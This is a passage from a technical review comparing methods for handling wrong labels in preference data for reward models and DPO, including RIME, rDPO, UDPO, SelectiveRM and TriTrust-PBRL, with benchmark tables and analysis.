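| LossDiff-IRM | Middle range, 64% | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1 | 75.9 | 78.4 |

Model capacity does not explain the conflict. All four models have about 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3 family, yet opposite rules helped them. Qi and colleagues' reward models were smaller, so hard pairs should have harmed them most if capacity were the explanation. Capacity may influence how many pairs to keep. With BeeS, for example, a tenth of the data raised the length-controlled win rate from 39.7 to 46.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only from 50.0 to 50.2 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter version.

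Differences in label noise could in principle reconcile the results, because a hard pair is worth keeping if its label is right, but the rules conflict even on the same dataset. Comparisons between datasets give mixed evidence. Selective DPO found that hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback than in the cleaner Argilla data, which fits the noise explanation. However, the small-gap rule's gain in win rate over random selection was slightly larger on SHP than on UltraFeedback, even though SHP appears noisier. According to Pan and colleagues, the label-checking tool Cleanlab flagged 48 per cent of ratings in SHP and 6 per cent in UltraFeedback. This comparison is not decisive, because Cleanlab's flags are a poor measure of noise.

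The most likely explanation is that the studies define and measure the margin differently. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins in UltraFeedback, and some pairs with large implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. By contrast, implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. On the Reddit summaries, keeping the pairs with the largest external margins produced a win rate of 66 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for random selection. Keeping those with the largest implicit margins produced only 31 per cent.

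The selecting model's training also differs. BeeS uses a model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset it selects from, so a strongly negative margin means that a label contradicts the pattern in similar labels. Qi and colleagues use a model trained on other preferences. When its preference contradicts a label, the label may be wrong, or the dataset's labels may be based on different qualities, in which case the new model can learn something from the pair. They tried three selecting models and got similar results, but all three had already had extensive preference training.

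The share of pairs kept probably matters too. Qi and colleagues tested Selective DPO on UltraFeedback with 10 per cent of the pairs instead of 50, and it did slightly worse than random selection. Gao and colleagues had warned that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which differs from the original procedure, so the comparison may not be fair.

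Settling the question would require testing all the rules with the same selecting model, target model and subset size, on data with known flips. For now, the evidence is best for removing pairs with strongly negative margins, as measured by a model trained on other pairs from the same dataset. The evidence for keeping only the hardest pairs is much weaker.

### SelectiveRM: filtering ratings of single responses

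Known flips make it easier to tell whether a filter is removing errors. Pan and colleagues added them when testing SelectiveRM, the method described earlier that leaves out ratings inconsistent with those of similar responses. For each rating i and prediction j, it computes a matching cost:

cost = squared distance between the two texts' representations + loss between rating i and prediction j.

The reward model trains only on the ratings that match most closely. The best share of ratings to keep was close to one minus the noise rate, so the method works best with an estimate of that rate.

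The comparison included co-teaching and F-correction. F-correction adjusts the training loss for estimated error rates, which it assumes are the same for every response with the same true rating. ILDE, which estimates a distribution over the possible labels for each example, was the closest competitor. The table gives R² scores, where higher is better.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
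|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM clearly outperformed co-teaching and F-correction. Its lead over ILDE was small, and ILDE had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer (0.077 against 0.087). Co-teaching, which selects examples, did about as well as F-correction, which corrects the loss, so selection is not automatically better.

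Leaving examples out was the most valuable part of SelectiveRM, unlike in ROPO. When Pan and colleagues made SelectiveRM match every rating, its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.772 to 0.710. When they kept the filter but ignored the similarity between texts, it fell only to 0.751. The three versions ranked in the same order on the other two datasets.

The benefit did not shrink in larger models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM raised R² by 0.087 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by 0.089 with the 72-billion version. These results suggest that larger models still need protection from wrong labels, though they may cope better with difficult pairs.

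The better reward models also improved language models trained with them. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7 to 74.5 per cent on the harmful requests in HarmBench, and from 65.8 to 68.4 per cent on a set of attempts to bypass safety training.

These results may not carry over fully to preference pairs. The experiments used ratings reduced to good or bad, and most trained a small network on text representations from an existing reward model. That model had already learned something about good responses, which probably made inconsistent ratings easier to find.

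### Curating data before release

Dataset builders can also select pairs before releasing a dataset. Qi and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. A reward model trained on a random tenth of Skywork, about 7,700 pairs, scored 71.9 per cent on RewardBench, while one trained on all 385,000 pairs in SHP scored 70.1. Better labels may explain only part of the difference, because Skywork's prompts may also be closer to the benchmark's.

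Filtering an already well-curated set can make results worse. Training on all of Skywork gave an average score of 78.1 per cent, more than two points higher than training on the selected tenth. With the selected tenth, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5 to 61.4 per cent, but the average hid much of this drop because the chat and safety scores rose.

The largest curation projects correct some labels and remove others. Skywork-Reward-V2, for instance, uses human-verified examples to relabel many more pairs than people could judge themselves, though any mistakes in those examples can spread to the relabelled pairs.

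Selection can also happen while a dataset is still growing. In each of three rounds, Deng and colleagues had a Llama-3-8B chat model generate new responses to 20,000 prompts, and an external reward model chose the best and worst response to each. Training on the 5,000 pairs that BeeS ranked highest in each round gave a final length-controlled win rate of 48.5 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for training on all 20,000. Even pairs chosen for their large margin under one reward model were often ambiguous under another.

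## Selection compared with other defences at the same query budget

Cheng and colleagues describe RIME as improving robustness "while preserving feedback-efficiency". In their results, RIME usually learns more than PEBBLE from the same number of noisy labels, but it still needs more labels as noise increases. On three tasks, doubling RIME's labels at 30 per cent noise did not quite match its performance at 20 per cent.

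### RIME, PEBBLE and PEBBLE's successors

Cheng and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels on six tasks. The table averages the results over five noise rates from 10 to 30 per cent. The first three rows give returns and the last three give success rates in per cent.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Running | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
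| Four-legged robot | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50 | 43 | 27 | 43 | 86 |
| Sweep Into | 19 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Hammer | 26 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 42 |

RIME had the best average on five tasks and matched PEBBLE on the sixth. SURF, RUNE and MRN, successors to PEBBLE designed to need less feedback, did worse than PEBBLE on every task. Label noise seems to be the reason, at least for MRN. With error-free labels, MRN succeeded on Hammer in 67 per cent of attempts and PEBBLE in 37 per cent, though both results varied widely between runs.

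The budgets in this comparison grew with the noise. The walking task had 500 labels when noise was below 20 per cent and 1,000 when it was 20 per cent or more. All the other budgets also doubled at 20 per cent, and Hammer's rose from 20,000 to 80,000 at 30 per cent. Raising the budgets is fair to every method but hides part of the effect of noise, so Cheng and colleagues also ran RIME and PEBBLE on fixed budgets, with five runs per result.

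| Task and budget | Method | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 30% noise, double budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Walking, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 | 431 |
| Four-legged robot, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Four-legged robot, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 | 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | RIME | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 | 22.0 |
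| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | – |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 36.6 | 20.0 | 15.7 | – |

The best evidence that RIME uses feedback efficiently comes from comparing it on the basic budget with PEBBLE on twice that budget. At 20 and 30 per cent noise, RIME did better in five of the six comparisons on the first three tasks, so it often needs at most half as many labels as PEBBLE.

RIME can also do worse than PEBBLE, which has no filter. At 30 per cent noise on the basic budget, RIME lost its lead on the four-legged robot and scored about two and a half standard errors below PEBBLE on Hammer. With so few labels and so much noise, the reward model may never become accurate enough to filter them.

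On the walking task, both methods need more labels as noise increases, at about the same rate. Given twice as many labels at 30 per cent noise as at 20 per cent, each scored slightly lower, which is consistent with the earlier information formula. At 40 per cent noise, extra labels hardly helped RIME. Its return was 498 with 1,000 labels, 501 with 5,000 and 555 with 10,000.

### The test with human labellers

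The five students who taught the hopper to backflip gave RIME and PEBBLE 100 labels each, in batches of ten. Cheng and colleagues ran the two algorithms at the same time and shuffled the clips from both together, so the students did not know which algorithm they were teaching. Each student spent about five minutes judging clips, within a session of about 20 minutes.

RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, even though nearly 40 per cent of the labels counted as wrong. If all the wrong labels had been random flips, 100 labels would have been worth only about four clean ones. That is surely too few to teach a backflip, so many of the wrong labels were probably not random mistakes. The result shows that selection can help with real people's labels, but it covers only one task.

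### Losses designed for random flips

Robust losses change how strongly each label pulls on the model. In the formulas below, P is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Ordinary DPO has a loss of −ln P and a pull of 1 − P.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a less certain target. Eric Mitchell proposed a DPO version, cDPO, in 2023. Its loss is

−(1 − ε) ln P − ε ln(1 − P),

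where ε is the assumed noise rate. Xu and colleagues show that this lowers every label's pull by ε. It stops the model from becoming too confident, but it does not undo the flips. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, smoothing with ε = 20 per cent lowers the learned probability of a response that everyone prefers from 80 to 68 per cent, as if a second round of flips had hit the labels.

Bias correction, the approach of rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

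[−(1 − ε) ln P + ε ln(1 − P)] / (1 − 2ε).

This correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's gradient weight, where ε is the noise rate. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the added weight favours the better response by exactly enough to cancel the flips on average. The method needs an accurate estimate of ε, and in a small dataset the share of flipped labels on each kind of pair may differ from the average. The added weight also stays the same size after the model has memorised a flipped label.

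Symmetric losses do not need the noise rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which a label and its opposite always add up to a constant K. An example is 1 − P, the term that ROPO adds to the DPO loss, where K = 1. If the average loss on correct labels is L, random flips change it to

(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εK.

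As long as ε is below 50 per cent, the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct labels. Nishimori and colleagues prove that such a loss can recover the right order of the responses, which is enough to improve the language model even if it does not recover the size of the gaps between them.

Their proof also allows the error rate to depend on which of the two responses is better, provided both rates are below 50 per cent. It therefore does not cover an annotator who always chooses one model's answers, although the paper gives such an annotator as an example of the problem.

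An upper limit on the noise rate is enough for the loss that Wang and colleagues propose, called UDPO:

−ln(P + a(1 − P)), where a = ε/(1 − ε).

If the true noise rate is lower than the assumed one, training still has the right optimum. The proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same response in each pair. If people split 60/40 on a pair, an assumed noise rate of 40 per cent leads the model to predict that 100 per cent prefer the majority response, because the assumed noise accounts for every minority label.

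The next table shows how these losses act on a clear pair that the model ranks correctly with 95 per cent confidence, with ε set to 20 per cent. A positive pull favours the recorded label. The last column sums the pulls from 80 correct and 20 flipped labels, counting those towards the better response as positive. With 100 correct labels, DPO's total would be 4.7.

| Loss | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flip | Total for 80 correct and 20 flipped |
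|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −15.3 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −27.3 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | 4.7 |
| Symmetric, 1 − P | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| UDPO | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

DPO and cDPO reduce the model's confidence where it is correct, while the other three increase it. With the symmetric loss, however, a correct label that contradicts a confident mistake also has a pull of only 0.05, so the model is slow to correct itself.

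Wang and colleagues tested most of these losses on the same labels and tuned each method's settings. They also included Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with large losses. They used the setup described earlier, and the table again averages win rates over the four model-dataset combinations.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77 | 70 | 60 |
| cDPO | 74 | 68 | 60 |
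| rDPO | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| Dr. DPO | 85 | 83 | 76 |
| UDPO | 86 | 85 | 77 |

As the calculation suggests, smoothing did not help. The other losses improved on DPO even without added flips, probably because the original labels already contain errors. The comparison did not include a selection method.

### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair its own correction, δ, which can explain away a label that does not fit. Their method, R³M, sets the probability of the recorded label to σ(m + δ), where m is the model's score gap in favour of that label. A penalty of λ × |δ| keeps most corrections at zero. The best correction for a pair is

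δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

The correction is positive only when the model gives the label a probability below 1 − λ, and it caps the label's pull at λ. With λ = 0.5, the clear flip in the table would have a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can recover the true reward even if someone chooses the errors deliberately, but only if the errors make up a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. A constant noise rate of 20 or 30 per cent violates that condition. R³M also did worse in their experiments when more labels were wrong. In one test, they reversed the labels on the clearest pairs while teaching a simulated cheetah to run. With about 6 per cent of labels reversed, ordinary training reached 94 per cent of the return available with the true reward, and R³M reached 90 per cent. With a quarter reversed, ordinary training reached 9 per cent and R³M reached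 21 per cent.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large set of possible reward functions and narrows it without judging individual labels. A label preferring clip A to clip B counts as a vote for every function that scores A at least as high as B. After each batch of N labels, the method keeps the functions with at least (1 − γ)N votes, where γ is the share of errors it tolerates.

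Suppose a batch has ten labels and γ is 0.3. The true reward function agrees with every correct label, so it is kept as long as no more than three labels are wrong. At 20 per cent noise, a batch of ten has more than three errors about 12 per cent of the time, and one such batch can eliminate the true function. In a batch of 100, the chance of more than 30 errors is about 0.6 per cent. The method therefore needs large batches or a large γ, but with a large γ each batch eliminates fewer wrong functions. Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks with error rates of 20 and 30 per cent.

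### Learning which pairs to trust

A training program can also learn how much weight to give each pair. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) first work out the ideal weights. Suppose people would split 95/5 on a pair, but 20 per cent of labels are flipped, so the recorded split is 77/23. A label for the better response should then have about 5.7 times the weight of one for the worse response, because 95/5 is about 5.7 times 77/23.

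The true split is unknown in practice, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights from the difference and the sum of the two responses' DPO scores. To train it without verified labels, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. The network learns weights that make the language model prefer the same response for both versions. This rewards consistency rather than accuracy, so the method would miss a bias that survives translation.

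GPT-5.1 compared answers from two models trained on the same preference labels, some of which had been randomly flipped. One was Llama-2-7B trained with the defence being tested, and the other was trained with ordinary DPO. At 20 per cent noise, the model trained with the defence won 62 per cent of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 65 per cent on HH-RLHF. At 40 per cent noise on HH-RLHF, it won 41 per cent, lost 17 per cent and tied the rest.

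The weights separated flipped labels from correct ones well in some settings and barely in others. On the summaries at 20 per cent noise, flipped pairs had an average weight of 0.33 and correctly labelled pairs 0.72, so flips carried only 10 per cent of the total weight. On HH-RLHF at 40 per cent noise, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, and flips still carried 39 per cent. The gain over DPO in that setting must have come mostly from something other than detecting flips.

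Setting each pair's weight to P, a much simpler rule, did nearly as well as learning the weights in several settings. When Qu and colleagues tried it on the summaries at 30 per cent noise, the win rate was 61.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the learned weights. The learned weights did clearly better on the summaries at 40 per cent noise (61 per cent against 49) and on HH-RLHF at 30 per cent noise (74 per cent against 64).

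All of these experiments used random flips. FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, is designed for errors that depend on the pair. Its loss is

−ln((1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)),

with a separate ε for each pair. A small model predicts ε from features such as response length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the two DPO scores. If ε is the same for every pair, this is UDPO's loss plus a constant. When ε is above 50 per cent, the label pulls in the opposite direction, so FA-DPO can also correct labels. It works only if the chosen features predict the errors, which they cannot do for random flips.

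### Learning which annotators to trust

When several people supply the labels, it helps to record who gave each one. Suppose four annotators each label 125 pairs, and one of them always gives the wrong answer. Without a record of who gave each label, a quarter of the 500 labels look randomly flipped, and the set is about as informative as 125 clean labels. A perfect filter would keep the 375 correct labels, while reversing all the labels from the annotator who is always wrong would give 500 correct ones.

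Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. It gives each annotator k a trust value α, and sets the probability that this annotator prefers clip A to clip B at

σ(α(R(A) − R(B))).

A reliable annotator gets a positive α, one who answers at random gets an α near zero, and one who is consistently wrong gets a negative α, which reverses their labels. The annotators do not have to judge the same pairs, because all their labels train one reward model.

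Reversing the reward function and every trust value at once leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot be used to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every annotator and a reward model that scores all clips as zero, so the first updates follow the majority. In a test with artificial data, the method recovered the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, and in none of the 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three adversaries.

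TriTrust-PBRL was then compared with PEBBLE, RIME and MCP, a method that mixes preference pairs to dilute the errors. Each task had three reliable annotators and one who systematically preferred the worse clip. On Sweep Into, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded in about 85 per cent of attempts and RIME in roughly half as many, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On the running task, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, and RIME, the next best, reached at most 570. The gaps were much smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random instead.

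An annotator who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. Hosseini and colleagues trained the walking figure with 500 labels from five simulated annotators, two of them reliable. The return was 263 when the other three guessed, and 533 when one of those three was consistently wrong instead. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 labels.

The method assumes that everyone is trying to judge by the same standard, so it may treat a minority with different but legitimate preferences as adversaries and reverse their labels. It also does not help when every label comes from the same person.

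### Selection in direct comparisons

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with four general defences, each added to PEBBLE, at 30 per cent random noise. The simplest drops the pairs with the largest losses, increasing the share dropped from zero to a fixed level. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) studies a theoretical version of this rule, which jointly chooses the reward model and the share 1 − ε of the pairs that fit it best.

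Two of the other defences change the loss. One uses mean absolute error, which is a symmetric loss, and the other uses Taylor cross-entropy, which lies between mean absolute error and the ordinary loss. The query budgets were 1,000 labels for walking, 4,000 for the four-legged robot, 20,000 for Button Press and 80,000 for Hammer.

| Defence | Walking | Four-legged robot | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
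| None (PEBBLE) | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28 | 4 |
| Taylor cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36 | 20 |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71 | 18 |
| Dropping the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74 | 38 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80 | 59 |

Both selection methods had higher averages than every robust loss on all four tasks. Dropping the largest losses scored close to RIME on the four-legged robot and Button Press. RIME led by more on walking and Hammer, but both leads are below one and a half standard errors if each result averages five runs, as the matching figures elsewhere in the study do.

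RIME's lead on the walking task may come from its warm start rather than its moving threshold. On both walking and Button Press, RIME's two thresholds without the warm start did worse than a rule that drops the labels with the largest losses. That rule had an advantage, though, because the most it could drop was 30 per cent of labels, which was the true noise rate.

Two other details make the comparison less fair. Cheng and colleagues tried label smoothing at only one setting, which suits a noise rate of 5 per cent. PEBBLE's score of 125 on the four-legged robot matches its result with half the labels, but elsewhere the study reports 165 with the full 4,000.

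Selection was less convincing with language models. Bukharin and colleagues trained a DPO model, removed the pairs with small or negative score gaps, and trained a second model on the rest. On Reddit summaries, this filter had a win rate of 62.6 per cent, compared with 62.1 for R³M and 57.7 for ordinary DPO. On dialogues from HH-RLHF, its win rate was 55.1 per cent, below R³M at 64.1 and ordinary DPO at 59.9. The filter also took twice as much training as R³M.

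Patterned errors are even harder to filter out, because a model learns them like real preferences. Xu and colleagues also compared FA-DPO with ROPO in their test with patterned flips. The table gives win rates against each model before preference training.

| Method | Pythia-1B, cleaned HH-RLHF, 20% | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 40% | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
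| DPO | 30.0 | 26.9 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| cDPO | 62.3 | 49.1 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 34.6 |
| rDPO | 53.6 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| ROPO | 54.3 | 49.2 | 62.8 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 36.4 |
| FA-DPO | 82.9 | 78.6 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

On UltraFeedback with 40 per cent of labels flipped, ROPO scored lower than DPO with Llama and only one point higher with Mistral. The test favours FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to predict them. They made the prediction harder, though, by giving FA-DPO only the length features.

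### Choosing and combining defences

A comparison at equal budgets should also count the queries needed to set up each defence, such as those used in the audit that gives rDPO its noise rate. UDPO needs only a rough upper limit on that rate, and recording who gave each label requires no queries.

Among the methods compared here, only ROPO combines selection with a robust loss, so most advice on combining methods is based on reasoning rather than experiments. It makes sense to address unreliable annotators and patterned errors first, because a loss-based filter works best on the random flips that remain.

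A robust loss applied after the filter should use the noise rate of the filtered labels. If a filter lowers the noise from 30 to 14 per cent, for example, the extra pull in rDPO should fall from 0.75 to 0.19. Keeping the old value would make the model much too confident. UDPO tolerates an overestimate of the noise rate, at least on clear pairs, so it is easier to combine with selection.

| Defence | Needed beforehand | Labels lost | Extra computation | Noise it suits | Use with selection |
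|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the largest losses | Rough noise rate | Some correct ones, mostly on hard pairs | Little in control; up to a second training run for text | Random flips on clear pairs | – |
| RIME | Several settings, but no noise rate | Some correct ones, especially early on | Little | Random flips, with enough labels to train a judge | – |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | Smoothing rate | None | None | Light noise | Little evidence of a benefit |
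| Bias correction (rDPO) | Accurate noise rate | None | None | Random flips in large datasets | Re-estimate the noise rate after filtering |
| UDPO | Upper limit on the noise rate | None | None | Random flips on clear pairs | Suitable after a filter |
| Symmetric loss | Nothing | None | None | Random flips below 50% | Part of ROPO's loss |
| R³M | Penalty λ | None | Negligible | A small share of errors, even deliberate ones | Positive corrections can mark pairs for relabelling |
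| Learned weights | Reworded prompts or a few verified labels | None, but some count for little | Extra passes in every training step | Random flips, best below 40% | Replaces the filter |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict errors | None | Little | Errors that follow a pattern | Apply before the filter |
| TriTrust-PBRL | Annotator identities and a reliable majority | None | Little | Annotators who are consistently wrong | Apply before the filter |
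| Hypothesis-space cutting | Limit on errors per batch | None | Searching many reward functions | Control tasks with a bounded share of errors | Replaces the filter |

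## When selection fails and how to detect it

Most of the evidence for selection comes from experiments in which researchers flipped labels at random. Real labellers err more on some pairs than on others, and a filter that catches random flips may keep those errors and discard correct labels instead. It can also treat honest disagreement between labellers as error.

### Errors that depend on the pair

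Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that followed a pattern. A scripted labeller judged clips by their true reward, and the researchers then reversed 10 to 40 per cent of the labels. They concentrated the reversals on one of these kinds of pair:

- pairs of similar clips, with similarity measured either directly or after a small neural network had compressed each clip;
- pairs in which the clips differ greatly in the torque applied to the joints;
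- pairs for which the reward model in training predicts nearly equal returns;
- pairs that combine close predictions with one of the other features.

The table gives RIME's average return and standard deviation over five runs, with 30 per cent of the labels reversed.

| Labels reversed | Walking | Running (HalfCheetah) | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
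| Similar clips, direct | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |
| Similar clips, compressed | 663 ± 173 | 369 ± 163 | 230 ± 152 |
| Large torque differences | 625 ± 94 | 440 ± 86 | 216 ± 70 |
| Close predictions | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
| Close predictions and similar clips, direct | 369 ± 169 | 295 ± 132 | 156 ± 129 |
| Close predictions and torque | 338 ± 201 | 403 ± 50 | 130 ± 67 |

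The harm is clearest on the running task. Moving the errors to pairs with close predictions cut the return from 473 to 182, a drop of more than four standard errors. With 40 per cent of labels reversed, the return fell from 309 to 2.

RIME's loss threshold cannot catch these errors, because either label has a loss of about 0.69 when the model predicts 50/50. The test is also harsher than ordinary uncertainty. A person guessing on the closest pairs would be right half the time, but at a noise rate of 30 per cent the test reverses every label on the closest 30 per cent of pairs, which gives the model consistent evidence for the wrong ranking.

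Patterned errors were not always worse than random ones. Li and colleagues tested eight error patterns at four noise rates. RIME's return was lower with patterned errors than with random flips in 30 of 32 comparisons on the running task and 24 of 32 on the four-legged robot, but in only 11 of 32 on the walking task. The walking result is partly due to a weak baseline, since RIME's return with random flips on that task was about half what Cheng and colleagues had reported.

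Some patterns of label error may even help the filter. On Button Press with 30 per cent noise, RIME's return was 2,782 with random flips and 3,477 when the errors fell on pairs that differed greatly in how far the robot's hand moved. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to treat large movements as a sign of bad labels. The return was 865 when the errors fell on pairs with close predictions.

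One of the eight patterns was designed to evade RIME. It reversed labels where the reward model gave the wrong answer a fairly high probability, so that the false label would have a small loss. At 30 per cent noise, this cut the four-legged robot's return from 313 to 85. On the walking task, however, RIME did better with this pattern than with random flips (550 against 363).

### Is no filter better?

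Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which tries to remove wrong labels. They report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four in 94 per cent of cases on the running task, 63 per cent on the walking task and 56 per cent on the four-legged robot. RIME does better on final returns in the same study. The next table counts these results for random flips and seven patterns, each at four noise rates.

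| Task | RIME had the highest return of the four | RIME beat PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 6 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| Walking | 16 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Four-legged robot | 23 of 32 | 28 of 32 |

The published percentages may be based on whole learning curves. By final return, RIME usually helped on the four-legged robot and usually hurt on the running task, but many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. A larger gap appeared on the running task when the errors were on close predictions. At 30 per cent noise, RUNE scored 413, PEBBLE 322 and RIME 182. At 40 per cent, all three unfiltered methods scored between 171 and 211, while RIME scored 2.

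Knowing the pattern of errors makes filtering much easier. When errors fell on similar clips in the walking task, Li and colleagues ranked the pairs by similarity and trained on the least similar ones, keeping a share equal to one minus the noise rate. This consistently beat RIME alone. Keeping only the least similar half also helped when the noise rate was 30 or 40 per cent. A user would need an audit to learn that the errors fell on similar clips.

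### Harmless errors on close pairs

Wrong labels can be almost harmless when the behaviours being compared are nearly identical. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that can interpret images, to compare pictures from CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest version got 45.8 per cent of the labels wrong. If those errors had been random, each label would have carried less than 1 per cent of the information in a correct one. Yet the agent trained on these labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's mistakes involved poles leaning at nearly the same angle, so the agent could still learn the task from the labels on clearer pairs.

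The results for larger models are less clear. The 32-billion-parameter version mislabelled 7 per cent of pairs, and the agent's return was −158, compared with −22 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Each of these figures comes from a single run. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, no version's labels produced a successful policy. Some of the labelling errors on this task were on clear pairs, for example when the model failed to register that a ball was already in the goal.

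The CartPole result seems to contradict the running task, where errors on close pairs did a lot of damage. But "close" probably means different things in the two tasks. In CartPole, the two pictures were almost equally good, so ranking them wrongly did little harm. On the running task, the pairs were close only in the reward model's predicted returns, which may be similar for two very different clips while the model is still learning. An audit should therefore measure closeness by the expert's judgement as well as the model's predictions.

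### Queries that work against the filter

PEBBLE and RIME request labels for pairs on which their reward networks disagree, and these tend to be close pairs. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, proved an approximate version of this for networks whose scoring errors are equally large on every pair. It happens because the logistic function is steepest at a score gap of zero, where a small change in the gap moves the predicted probability by a quarter of that change, compared with 4.5 per cent at a gap of 3. The same uncertainty about the scores therefore produces about 5.5 times as much disagreement at a gap of zero as at a gap of 3.

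When human labellers compared clips in the same study, their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank. A loss filter also works worst on pairs with similar returns, because it either rejects both possible labels, which wastes the query, or accepts both, which lets errors through.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with people labelling clips of the walking figure. Labellers could skip unclear pairs. The comparison method, OPRL, always queried the pairs with the most disagreement.

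| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that received a preference | 63% | 53% |
| Preferences that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return after training | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |

Out of 100 queries, OPRL would get about 36 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, while CLARIFY would get about 55 correct and 8 wrong. If the errors were random, OPRL's labels would be as useful as about 6 clean labels, and CLARIFY's as about 35. These figures come from only three runs of 100 labels per method. The true difference is probably smaller, because errors on close pairs usually do less harm than random ones.

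CLARIFY uses the pairs a labeller skips to find clearer ones. It trains a network to place two clips far apart if the labeller could tell which was better, and close together if the labeller skipped the pair. It then estimates how often pairs at each distance get a clear answer, and samples more heavily from the distances where clear answers are more common. Among the remaining pairs, it picks those with the most disagreement. With a scripted labeller that skipped close pairs, 63 per cent of its queries on the Hammer task were clear, compared with 13 per cent for OPRL.

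Asking only about the clearest pairs is also a mistake. When Mu and colleagues tried it, success fell from 77.5 to 61.3 per cent on a dial-turning task and from 68.0 to 48.6 per cent on Sweep Into. They think the chosen pairs were too alike. S-EPOA also strikes a balance, multiplying a score for disagreement by one for the expected difference in return between the behaviours that produced the clips. It outperformed RIME and PEBBLE on most tasks when labels on close pairs were random, although some of the gain may come from the more varied behaviour it learns before the queries begin.

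There is still a good case for uncertain queries. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning (2026)* argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based queries led to higher returns than other ways of choosing pairs, even though they drew more ties. However, the benchmark's labeller could declare a tie instead of guessing.

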